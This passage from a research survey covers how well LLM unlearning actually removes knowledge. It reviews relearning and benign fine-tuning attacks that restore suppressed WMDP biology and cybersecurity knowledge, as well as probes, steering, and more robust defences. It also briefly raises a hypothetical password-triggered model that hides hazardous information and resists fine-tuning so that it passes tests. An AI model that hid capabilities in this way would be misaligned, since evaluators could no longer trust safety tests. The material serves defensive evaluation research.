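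A comment under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a hypothetical model that gives hazardous information only when the prompt contains a password, and that also resists fine-tuning. Retraining on T would recover nothing, so the model would pass the test even though it obviously had the information. The commenter considered such resistance unlikely, because an attacker with the weights can try many kinds of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, support this. When they tried a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, they got as much accuracy from the protected model as from the original.

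Retraining can even hide knowledge. Guo and colleagues tried their own method with many settings, and one left accuracy on Years at 53.8% after unlearning and 29.1% after retraining on T. The model clearly knew many of the dates before retraining, and retraining must have made it worse at producing them, but Guo and colleagues list this as a case in which the attack recalled no knowledge. A tester who looked only at the final score would wrongly conclude that the knowledge had been removed, so it makes sense to count the higher of the two scores.

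### Defences that hold up better

By 2025, researchers were designing unlearning methods with this test in mind. Sondej and Yang argued that the treatments in the original experiments failed because they did too much collateral damage. In 50 unlearning runs, they recorded the accuracy on hazardous questions when the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. Retraining on T later never raised accuracy above that level. The forgetting achieved without side effects lasted, while retraining could usually reverse the rest.

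Sondej and Yang blame the 5% cap for the near-total recovery in Deeb and Roger's results, but the cap explains only part of it. That cap applied to accuracy, while their own 0.1% limit applies to loss, so the two percentages aren't comparable. A tighter cap wouldn't have made the older methods work either. When they held gradient difference and circuit breaking to the 0.1% limit, neither method lowered accuracy on the unwanted facts by more than one point. Their alternative, CIR, removes from each update the directions common to many texts, so that training acts mostly on what is specific to the unwanted fact.

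Guo and colleagues argue that knowledge returns after retraining because unlearning alters only a few layers, which mask intact knowledge in the rest. Their method, KUnBR, first unlearns in the ordinary way and finds the blocks of layers that respond most strongly to the forget set. It then transplants each block into a copy of the original model, freezes everything else and unlearns again. On WMDP-Deduped, retraining on T raised the treated Llama's accuracy from 29.2% to 38.8% and the treated Zephyr's from 23.6% to 42.7%. This restored about a third of the above-chance accuracy that the original Llama had before retraining, and about half of the original Zephyr's.

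The most detailed results come from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They analyzed activations on forget-domain text by principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most from one piece of text to another. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and carry general features, such as topic. Many minor components carry details of particular passages. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining on T often reversed more than 90% of the change. A simplified mathematical model of training gives the share of the change that $n$ steps of retraining reverse along component $k$:

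$$r_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, the training that reverses 90% of the change along the larger one reverses only about 2% along the smaller.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average activation and the largest components before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the minor ones. They combined it with several other techniques, including MLP Breaking and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers, where models seem to store many facts, towards right angles to their original values. SAM searches for weights at which small changes don't undo the unlearning. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on V before and after retraining on T, measured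 as the average probability given to the right option.

| Treatment | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
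| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.6% → 36.9% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The bottom row, which combines all three techniques, is a big change from 2024. After RMU, about 90% of the above-chance accuracy came back on WMDP-Cyber and Years. After the combination, 20% came back on WMDP-Cyber, 14% on Years and only 4% on WMDP-Bio. General ability hardly suffered, as the MMLU score fell from 65.1% to about 64%.

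CIR produced most of the improvement on all three datasets, and MCU barely helped without it. On WMDP-Cyber, SAM with CIR did better than MCU with CIR, which Xiao and colleagues report only in an appendix. V contains a fifth of the original 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, or only about 41 and 29, so the 3.3-point advantage that MCU adds on WMDP-Bio amounts to about one question. Still, adding MCU also narrowed the gap between the two scores on every dataset for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

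Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at their own method. The attack trains the treated model until its activations on T match the original model's. Afterward, accuracy on V was 28.7% for cybersecurity, lower than after ordinary retraining, and 28.0% for biology, slightly higher than after ordinary retraining. The attack is a useful check for testers, but an attacker who had the original model would have no reason to use the treated one.

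Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, used a similar method but scored it differently. They split the WMDP questions evenly between T and V and measured the probability the model gave to each token of the correct answer. For Llama on biology, this probability was 1.7% after their treatment and rose to 3.3% after ten passes of retraining. This measure has no guessing rate. A model that had never learned the facts would still give some probability to a plausible phrase, so only a reference model could show whether 3.3% is higher or lower than that probability.

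### Starting from the same forget accuracy

Many papers summarize the test by the rise in accuracy during retraining, which is misleading when methods start from different scores. On Random Birthdays, Guo and colleagues report a rise of 7.0 points for both KUnBR (from 36.9% to 43.9%) and NPO (from 71.3% to 78.3%). NPO, which trains a model to disfavor the unwanted answers, looked as resistant as KUnBR because it had left most of the birthdays in place and there was little to recover. Guo and colleagues make the same point about RMU's small rise on MMLU.

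A very low starting score distorts the comparison in the other direction. MLP Breaking with CIR began at 20.2% on WMDP-Cyber, below chance, so part of its 17-point rise was a return to guessing. A score well below chance can itself be a sign of hidden knowledge, because a model needs some information about the right answer to avoid it more often than chance would explain.

To remove this distortion, Xiao and colleagues saved both models after every pass of unlearning, attacked each saved copy, and compared copies that had almost the same forget accuracy before the attack. On WMDP-Cyber, the attack raised accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9% without MCU and from 23.9% to 32.6% with it. MCU's advantage in the size of the rise was therefore 6.6 points, down from 11.3 in the original comparison. Its advantage in final accuracy changed much less, from 5.6 points to 6.3, which makes final accuracy the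 more reliable summary.

Sondej and colleagues equalized their methods differently, stopping each one when the model's outputs on ordinary text had drifted a fixed distance from the original model's. By then RMU and NPO had barely lowered the biology scores. Their high scores after retraining therefore show that they make the model forget little for a given amount of damage, but not that what it does forget is easy to restore. A developer choosing a method needs the comparison at equal damage, but a tester who wants to know whether forgetting lasts needs one at equal forget accuracy.

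Excess recovery has the same weakness, since it compares two rises in score. If a defended model starts at 20% and the reference at 34%, the defended model could gain 14 points merely by recovering from its treatment. The best starting point for the defended model is therefore the reference's score on V, which may be well above 25%. Excess recovery is then the difference between the final scores.

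## Recovery after training on related or harmless data

The held-out-facts test requires training on some of the removed facts, but a defended model can also regain removed knowledge after training on data that contains none of it. An attacker would then need no hazardous text, and a company fine-tuning the model for an unrelated job could accidentally restore the knowledge.

Recovery after training on related or harmless data is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, because the new data didn't contain the answers. The measure is again excess recovery, the defended model's gain minus the reference's gain after the same training. The subtraction is needed because facts are often related, and a model that never learned one can sometimes work it out from others. The reference's gain shows how much of the defended model's gain comes from this kind of inference.

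### Forgotten airplanes

The clearest case comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on 50,000 photographs in ten categories, then tried to make it forget 500 of the 5,000 airplanes. They chose atypical airplanes, which networks tend to misclassify unless they have trained on them. Ordinary airplanes would not have tested forgetting, because a network classifies nearly all of them correctly even without training on them.

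A network retrained without the 500 pictures got slightly under half of them right. Several treatments lowered the original network's accuracy on them to about the same level, so they had worked if judged by accuracy alone. These treatments included circuit breaking and SCRUB, which trains a network to give outputs that differ from its original ones on the forget set.

Siddiqui and colleagues then trained every network for ten more epochs on only the retained pictures. The treated networks' accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained network's accuracy didn't change, so the excess recovery was about 50 percentage points. Learning what airplanes look like in general from the 4,500 remaining airplane pictures can't explain this difference, because the retrained network trained on the same pictures and didn't improve.

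In versions of the experiment where the extra training included 100 of the forgotten airplanes, the reference network did get somewhat better at classifying the others. It didn't improve when the forgotten pictures came from all ten categories. Atypical airplanes evidently have a little in common, and without the reference a tester would have mistaken this improvement for recovered memory.

### Book titles, influenza and sentence form

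Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found similar recovery in language models. In one experiment, they made a small model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, one of whom wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After training on questions that mentioned only the first book, the model could name the second again. In another, they removed Harry Potter material from Llama 2 and retrained it on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger, and it began to produce her name. These attacks recovered more than 70% of the missing names when the unlearning had been light, but heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

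They also made Zephyr-7B forget the WMDP material by gradient ascent, which trains a model to have a higher loss on the unwanted text. Then they fine-tuned it on paragraphs of general knowledge that a language model had written from public articles, after checking that none of the paragraphs directly answered a test question. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The average grade was 5.9 before unlearning, 1.3 after unlearning and 6.2 after the fine-tuning.

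The book title is better evidence than the biology score. Nobody can guess "Le Petit Sultan" from the title of another book, so a never-trained model's gain would surely be close to zero. A biology answer can earn a good grade for being fluent and relevant, and the unlearned model was writing broken fragments, so some of its gain probably came from returning to normal sentences. The final score was also higher than the original model's, so unless the difference is noise, the fine-tuning must have improved something besides recall of the removed facts. Hu and colleagues don't include a never-trained model in their main results, so the size of the excess recovery in biology is unknown.

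Their explanation was that related text triggers recall of the forgotten material. A later benchmark, BLUR, seemed to support this, because retraining on text closer to the forgotten topic restored more of that material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that BLUR's retraining sets differed in size, so the models got different amounts of training. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and compared the best scores reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. When the forgotten topic was Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

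They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic. To test this, they made Llama 2 forget ten TOFU authors and asked it for the full names of some of them, given details such as birthplace and date of birth. They then retrained it either on other questions about the forgotten authors, such as their genre or awards, or on the same full-name question about different authors, such as one born in Taipei.

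After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training the model on questions about the same authors restored none of the names, but training it on questions about different authors restored names after a few steps. This is surprising because the questions about the same authors often contained the names the model was supposed to produce. Yoon and colleagues also used both sets to train a model that had never trained on the ten authors. It produced none of the names at any point, so the treated model's whole gain was excess recovery.

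The names seem to return because unlearning mostly affected the opening that the answers share, something like "The full name of the author is". Gradient ascent raises the loss on every word, so it pushes the shared opening in the same direction in every answer, while it pushes each name only in that name's own answers. Retraining on other authors restores the opening, and the model then produces the name again. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer returned after 50 steps of unlearning.

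Hu and colleagues had seen something similar with lists of first names. They trained Llama 2 on lists containing "Anthony Mark", applied unlearning to remove them, and retrained the model on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model then wrote "Mark" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, but in none if it had appeared once.

Virology papers don't all open with the same phrase, so sentence form probably matters less for hazardous knowledge than for TOFU. The finding is still a problem for a company that offers fine-tuning and screens customers' data for dangerous topics, because text on a harmless topic can have the right form.

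### Encyclopedia articles and the biology models

O'Brien and colleagues ran a version of this test on the *Deep Ignorance* models by training them on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. As training went on, the circuit-broken models' scores on the biology questions rose again, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

Nobody doubted that the circuit-breaking models still had the knowledge, since the method only interrupts its use. The experiment is therefore a useful check on the test itself, because it shows that training on harmless text exposes knowledge known to be present without having the same effect on a never-trained model. The size of the rise in scores is harder to interpret. The circuit-breaking models started below the filtered ones on the multiple-choice questions, so part of any rise there only brought them level.

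### When the reference recovers too

In all these cases the never-trained model gained little or nothing. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studies knowledge graph embedding models, where the never-trained model gains a good deal. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each made up of two things and a relation between them, such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw". An embedding model gives each thing and relation a list of numbers and uses these lists to score how plausible a fact is. Developers keep training such models as new facts arrive, so they would quickly find out if ordinary use undid a deletion.

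Fazel and colleagues deleted a tenth of the facts, then continued training on retained facts and new ones. They measured recall by hiding one end of each deleted fact and ranking the candidates. The score is 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so second place scores 0.5. A model retrained without the deleted facts also improved its recall of them, because facts in a graph predict one another. For example, someone born in Warsaw is probably Polish. The researchers therefore gave both models identical training and subtracted the retrained model's gain from the other model's. The difference is excess recovery, which they call leakage.

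The table gives their results for one standard graph and one type of embedding. The last column shows the excess recovery divided by the gap between the original and retrained models before the extra training.

| Treatment | Excess recovery | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroFisher | 0.074 | 129% |
| GraphDPO | 0.044 | 76% |
| KAU (their own method) | 0.022 | 38% |

GraphDPO is the clearest case of hidden knowledge because it started almost level with the retrained model, so its rise wasn't just a return from an unnaturally low score. ZeroFisher's 129% is harder to interpret. A figure above 100% means either that the treatment had pushed the deleted facts lower than the retrained model ranked them, or that the treated model finished further ahead of the retrained model than the original had been. The first seems more likely, and in that case part of the rise only reversed the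 excess lowering. All these figures are close to a worst case, because Fazel and colleagues chose the most damaging of 48 training set-ups for each method and measured the recovery at its peak.

In this kind of model, every fact about Marie Curie depends on a single list of numbers. Deleting one fact changes this list, which makes the model slightly worse at the others. Further training repairs the others by moving the list back, which also restores the deleted fact. The retrained model uses the same kind of list, but it never learned the fact, so further training has no deletion to undo.

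### Why relearning some facts restores others

Researchers knew of this effect long before machine unlearning became a research topic. Hinton and Sejnowski described it in 1986, and *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) analyzed it. Hinton and Plaut taught a small network 100 random pairings of ten-bit strings, then damaged this knowledge by training the network on five new pairings. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairings, the other 50 improved almost as quickly at first. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten. Because the pairings were random, none of them gave any information about the rest.

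Their explanation was that each pairing is spread over many weights, and each weight serves many pairings. Retraining on some pairings pushes all the weights back toward their old values, which helps the other pairings too. Stone and Jupp named the effect in *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) and proved when it occurs in simple linear networks.

Two weights are enough to show the geometry. Suppose a network has weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and has learned two facts:

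$$\text{A:}\quad w_1=3,\qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad 0.6\,w_1+0.8\,w_2=5.$$

Each fact is a line on a graph of the two weights, and the network gets that fact right at any point on the line. The lines cross at (3, 4), the only point where the network gets both facts right. Suppose some treatment moves the weights to (5, 5), and a tester then retrains the network on B alone. Training moves the weights to B's line by the shortest route.

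| Stage | Weights | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| After forgetting | (5, 5) | 2 | 2 |
| After retraining on B | (3.8, 3.4) | 0.8 | 0 |

The error on A has fallen from 2 to 0.8, although A played no part in the retraining. If the treatment had instead moved the weights to (4, 2), retraining on B would have raised the error on A from 1 to 1.6. For these two lines, retraining on B improves A for about 61% of the directions in which the treatment could move the weights. Stone and Jupp put the average over random pairs of facts at 68%, and proved that the probability approaches 1 in large networks, provided the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of weights.

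The size of the improvement is another matter. If the forgetting consists of random noise and the inputs point in random directions, the expected share of the lost accuracy that returns is

$$\frac{n_2}{n},$$

where $n_2$ is the number of facts retrained and $n$ the number of weights. With 100 weights, retraining on 90 facts recovers 90% of the loss on the rest. With 1,000 weights it recovers 9%. A language model has billions of weights, and a tester might retrain it on a few hundred facts. If unlearning were like random noise, almost nothing would come back.

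So the recovery in language models must depend on something the facts have in common. Hinton and Plaut's analysis already contained this idea. When a network's inputs are all zeros and ones, any two of them overlap, and retraining on one pairing improves another about 25% as much as retraining on that other pairing directly, however large the network is. When 50 pairings are retrained, these benefits add up, and the untouched pairings initially improve 94% as fast as the retrained ones. When the inputs average zero, most pairs of inputs hardly overlap in a large network, and the benefit of one pairing to another shrinks as the network grows.

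Unlearning treatments appear to work mostly along such shared directions. The common opening in TOFU's answers is one example, and Sondej and Yang's finding that unlearning France's capital weakens Spain's is another. Fazel and colleagues give a formula for how much of a treatment survives later training, under the simplifying assumption that the model responds linearly to small changes in its weights. Along each direction $k$ the surviving share is

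$$s_k=\frac{\sigma}{\lambda_k+\sigma}.$$

Here $\lambda_k$ measures how strongly movement in that direction affects the facts in the new training data, and $\sigma$ shrinks as training gets longer. Only 10% of the change survives if $\lambda_k$ is nine times $\sigma$, while 90% survives if it is a ninth of $\sigma$. If a treatment works along directions that many other facts use, training on those facts can therefore easily undo it, even if the training data includes none of the removed facts.

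### How far the weights moved

The other part of the usual explanation is that treatments change the weights only slightly. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between each treated network's weights and the original weights. Circuit breaking, SCRUB and random relabeling moved the weights least and were among the easiest to reverse. Methods that moved them further were generally harder to reverse.

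They also checked linear mode connectivity, which asks whether two networks are joined by a straight path of good networks. One mixes their weights in varying proportions,

$$\theta(m)=(1-m)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+m\,\theta_{\text{treated}},$$

and tests the result at each value of $m$ from 0 to 1. Between the original and the retrained network, accuracy collapsed partway along, even though both had started from the same random weights. Between the original and the SCRUB network it didn't. A treated network with no such barrier can get back to the original by a route along which it works well all the way, and ordinary training can easily follow a route like that.

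This evidence is only correlational, so Siddiqui and colleagues designed treatments to move the weights further from the original. One added random noise to every weight and then repaired the network with retained pictures. Another rewarded distance from the original. Both resisted recovery much better than the existing methods, though they somewhat reduced accuracy on new pictures. A third treatment created a large barrier without much distance and did worse than the other two, so distance predicted resistance to recovery better than the barrier did.

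Distance can't fully explain recovery, however. Hinton and Plaut found that their geometric argument works at any distance, although they had first assumed that the weights needed to stay near the old solution. In the two-weight example, doubling the displacement doubles all the errors and changes nothing else. Real networks aren't linear, so a large move may put a barrier between the weights and the old solution, which is probably why distance mattered for the image classifiers. But reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing any output. A large distance makes easy recovery less likely, but it doesn't prove anything about what the weights contain.

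A failure to recover also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, studied forgetting in which all the weights shrink toward zero by the same factor. In their linear networks, retraining on some facts then made the others worse on average. But anyone who knew the factor could recover every fact by scaling the weights back up, so a tester who relied on this kind of retraining would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

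### Recovery that does not indicate hidden knowledge

If the reference model improves as much as the defended model, the improvement isn't evidence of hidden knowledge. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) made the same distinction for early networks between recovery, which depends on the original learning, and generalization, which doesn't. The Warsaw example is generalization, as is an improvement at recognizing unusual airplanes after training on other unusual airplanes.

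An image classifier's recovery of a forgotten category doesn't prove that it had kept knowledge of that category. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) restored forgotten categories without using any pictures. They generated random points in the feature space that feeds the network's last layer, picked those the classifier was least sure about, labeled them as the forgotten category, and retrained only the last layer. Several treated networks then began to recognize real pictures of the category again. But reference networks, which had been retrained without the category, could also recover it to some extent, and only some of the treated networks recovered it more than the reference did. A network that has learned to tell many kinds of object apart produces features that partly separate a new kind as well.

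As in the held-out-facts test, a gain is weak evidence that knowledge remains if it only brings the defended model back up to the reference's level. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the two models' final accuracy instead of their gains.

Finally, the supposedly harmless data may contain the answers. Hu and colleagues checked their paragraphs for direct answers, but a paragraph on how influenza spreads can help a model answer a question that the paragraph never addresses. A tester can't rule this out by reading the data. Training the reference model on the same paragraphs would show how much a model can learn from them.

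## What probes of internal activations can and cannot show

Relearning and recovery tests train a model and check what knowledge returns. A probe, a small classifier like those Li and colleagues trained on activations, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It takes much less computation than a fine-tuning attack, and it can find information that the last layers don't pass on to the model's answers. But a probe's accuracy means little without a comparison, because the probe also learns from its own training.

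### Training the same probe on three models

A linear probe gives each possible label $c$ a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and picks the label with the highest score:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\,\big(w_c^{\top}h^{(\ell)}(x)+b_c\big).$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for input $x$, and training adjusts only $w_c$ and $b_c$. The probe is kept this simple because a larger classifier could compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model.

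Information may be readable in the middle of a model and not at the end, so testers train a separate probe for each layer. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's outputs, describes a typical method. Each question appears once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. At every layer, a probe learns to distinguish the two using the activations at the last token. The tester picks the best layer on one set of questions and reports its score on another, because the best of 30 or so layers will often beat chance by luck on the questions used to choose it.

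The tester then repeats the whole procedure on the unfiltered model and the reference. If the probe can't read the facts from the unfiltered model, its failure on the defended model says nothing. The reference shows how well the probe does when the knowledge is absent. With $P_U$, $P_R$ and $P_D$ for the probe's accuracy on the unfiltered, reference and defended models, the share of the readable difference that survived the treatment is

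$$\frac{P_D-P_R}{P_U-P_R}.$$

Each model needs its own newly trained probe, since two models may arrange the same information differently. The ratio is useful only when $P_U$ is well above $P_R$, which isn't always the case.

### Image categories that the outputs no longer show

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made image classifiers forget whole categories. They then froze every layer except the last, which they replaced with a probe trained on images from every category, including the forgotten ones. They did the same with the original classifiers and with classifiers retrained without those categories. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten categories.

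| Classifier | 1 of 10 forgotten | 1 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| Retrained without the categories | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |

NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forgotten pictures while training on the others. The treated classifiers' own outputs identified at most 5.5% of the forgotten pictures, and usually none. The probes identified more than half in every case, but this alone does not show that all three treatments had only hidden the categories.

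A probe's success does not by itself show that a network has kept knowledge it was meant to lose. In the ten-category task, a probe on a network that had never trained on one of the categories still recognized 77% of that category's pictures. When one category of a hundred was missing, a probe on the never-trained network did better than a probe on the original network. The probe had trained on labeled pictures of the missing category, and the features that the network had learned from other categories were good enough to separate it.

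The clearest evidence of hidden knowledge is in the last column, where the reference scores only 30%. By the formula above, random labels left 77% of the readable difference in place, and NegGrad+ left 68%. When ten of the hundred categories were forgotten, NegGrad+ left only 9%. When one was forgotten, the probe can't be used to judge anything, because $P_U$ is below $P_R$.

Gao and colleagues also explain how a classifier can lose a category so completely at the output while its features survive. The last layer has one list of weights per category, and in a well-trained network each list points toward its category's average features. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training to raise the loss makes the forgotten category's list point the opposite way. To check that changing the last layer was enough to lose the category, they changed only that layer. After random-label training,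 a hundred-category classifier recognized 0.2% of pictures in the forgotten category, although its features were exactly those of the original.

A cruder readout can sometimes be a better test than a linear probe. Gao and colleagues also assigned each picture to the category whose average features were closest. In the ten-category task, this method recognized 94% of the forgotten pictures using the original network's features and 47% using the reference's. The gap was 47 points, compared with 17 for the linear probe, because the cruder readout gave the reference less opportunity to learn the category. But the method isn't dependable, since the reference outscored the original, 71% to 60%, when one of 200 categories was forgotten.

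The paper's own unlearning method ties each category's weights to its average features, so that training can't simply turn the weights around. In the ten-category task, one version lowered the probe's accuracy to 31%. The paper treats scores below the reference's as an improvement on retraining and says that its versions consistently score lower, but two of the five scored above the reference in this task. A score of 31% is also a strange goal, because if a network can't separate a category that a never-trained network separates easily, the treatment has probably damaged it in a way that points to what someone wanted removed.

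Probing and relearning can give conflicting results for the same unlearning methods. Yong and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered 75% of a forgotten category after Amnesiac and 70% after SSD, though neither network's outputs showed any of it. In their relearning experiment, the networks treated with SSD recovered the category quickly, while those treated with Amnesiac never did. They call linear probing a useful sanity check that doesn't fully establish whether a network matches a retrained one.

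### How a probe can miss knowledge that is there

Li and colleagues probed RMU models for factual knowledge, and the probes scored only slightly above chance. As *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) describes the method, the tester trains a probe on half of the WMDP questions to predict which of the four options is right, then tests it on the other half. Despite the low probe scores, retraining brought most of the knowledge back. Deeb and Roger conclude that linear probes can recover information from activations but are too weak to detect information in the weights.

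Probes read a model's activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. A fact can be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations if the model never retrieves it. RMU has roughly this effect because it scrambles the activations that the later layers need to retrieve the fact. It leaves most of the weights unchanged, and the version that Rathi and Radford used trained parts of only three layers. A little fine-tuning can repair the scrambled activations, and then the later layers work as before.

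Another weakness is the small number of questions. Half of WMDP is about 1,800 questions, while Zephyr-7B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. With more activations than examples, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, so it may miss the pattern that carries over to new questions. Running the probe on the original Zephyr would show how much of the low score was due to this overfitting.

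A stronger readout than a linear probe finds more of the knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) adds a trainable copy of the model's own output stage at each layer and trains it to write out the forgotten answers. After training on some of the forget set, this decoder recovered answers to questions in the rest. The paper reports that on WMDP, TOFU and MUSE (another unlearning benchmark), current methods mostly leave the knowledge in the hidden layers and make the output stage insensitive to it. But a decoder that can write sentences can also learn more from its training examples than a linear probe can. In TOFU, answers about one author give clues to other answers. Training the same decoder on a reference model would show how many of the answers it could have learned that way.

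### Recognizing a topic without knowing its facts

Probes can also succeed on models that lack the knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe on each of their models to label tokens as medical or non-medical, using about two million labeled tokens and trying different layers. The probes did almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one. They did worse on the smallest models with token-level filtering, but this gap closed as model size increased.

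These were the models whose largest versions scored around chance on medical exams. Rathi and Radford's explanation for the refusal training, that the model only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar, fits here too. A model can detect that the word "metformin" is unfamiliar without knowing what the drug does. So a high score from a topic probe trained on a defended model is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

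Rathi and Radford tested their explanation with a harder task, distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers. If filtered models only separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, they should do poorly on this task, because both types of paper are unfamiliar. Models with token-level filtering did much worse than the unfiltered model. Models with document filtering did better, perhaps because they were trained on medical passages scattered through other documents. All these models had just 61 million weights, so this gap might also close with size.

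Even this task tests a finer kind of recognition rather than knowledge of facts. Someone who has never studied medicine could sort many of the papers by words such as "seizure" and "outbreak". Some of what a probe detects may also come straight from the input. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that probes do surprisingly well on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. It proposes measuring how many bits it takes to convey the labels to someone who has the activations, which reflects how hard the probe is to learn as well as its final accuracy. Trained and random models differ much more by this measure than by accuracy alone.

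To test knowledge of facts, a probe has to predict something that the input text doesn't reveal. For example, it could have to distinguish the sentence "The World Health Organization was founded in 1948" from the same sentence with 1949. Both have the same topic and nearly the same tokens, so a probe can use the model's activations to pick the true one only if the model has stored the date. The tester must also evaluate the probe on different facts from those used to train it, and the facts must be independent, as in Deeb and Roger's test. A probe on the reference model should then score about 50%.

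The wrong answers need to be chosen as carefully as the right ones. *LUMOS* takes them from the model's own output where it can, which might let a probe recognize them by their style. Its final score also averages the probe's ratings of correct answers alone, so a probe could raise it by calling every answer correct.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) shows how to keep a probe from learning the removed material. The models learned an artificial language in which rules turn hidden symbols into strings of tokens, and fine-tuning then removed some rules. The probe learned to name the hidden symbol behind a string using only strings made with rules the model was supposed to keep, and was then tested on strings made with a removed rule. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model still represents the removed rule. A low score could mean that the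 representation is gone or that it no longer resembles those of the kept rules. For hazardous knowledge, the equivalent would be to train a probe to recognize true statements about ordinary biology and test it on true and false statements about virology.

### Measuring how activations scatter

In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (November 2026), Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues propose a way to detect suppressed knowledge without training a probe or building a reference model. They ask a model questions about a subject, ask the same questions with the identifying names replaced, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The subtraction should cancel the effect of the shared wording and leave whatever the model associates with the subject. If the model knows the subject, they expect these differences to point in similar directions across questions.

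To measure this, they divide the questions into ten groups, average the differences within each group, and scale each average to length 1. With $d_b$ for the direction of group $b$, one of their measures of scatter is

$$1-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\neq b'}\,(d_b^{\top}d_{b'})^2.$$

It is 0 when all the groups point along the same line and 1 when they are all at right angles.

They tested ten open models on 96 questions about Harry Potter, which was in the models' training data, and 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors, who were not. The scatter was higher for the invented authors in every model, by an average of 0.69. A related measure without the subtraction separated the two subjects much less clearly. For these main results they chose the layer that separated the subjects best, but a fixed layer four-fifths of the way through the model also worked.

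The two sets of questions differ in more than whether the models had learned the answers. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so 100 questions must involve at least five authors, while the Harry Potter questions may replace the same few names again and again. This repetition could make the differences line up even in a model never trained on text about Harry Potter. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names may create artifacts, and their comparison of Star Wars with TOFU has the same problem. Testing such a model on the same questions would show whether the repetition has this effect. They regard such a model as prohibitively expensive, which is fair for Harry Potter, but the *Deep Ignorance* models would allow a similar check for biology.

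They then applied five unlearning methods to three models and tried to recover the knowledge. One result fits their theory well. After gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B produced none of the forgotten Harry Potter-style answers by their overlap score, yet its scatter had hardly changed. Across all the treated models, however, scatter was a poor guide to what an attacker could recover, so a tester can't tell from high scatter whether the knowledge is gone. When the prompt included worked examples, attackers recovered less from models with more scatter (a rank correlation of −0.51), but that attack recovered almost nothing from any model. For two other attacks, more scatter on related measures went with more recovery.

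### Editing the activations

A tester can also change the activations while the model is running and see whether the missing answers appear. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) does this with steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers added to the activations at chosen layers. The vectors came from the differences in activations between the original model and a second unlearned model on English questions. Adding them in the middle and later layers restored more than half of the performance the unlearned model had lost on the English forget set. A few fixed vectors can hardly contain the answers to many separate questions, so most of the recovered answers were probably still in the weights.

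O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar attack on models that had never learned the material. They searched for a change to the activations at five depths in the network that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same change while the model answered the test questions. The attack was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on the multiple-choice test but failed on the fill-in test.

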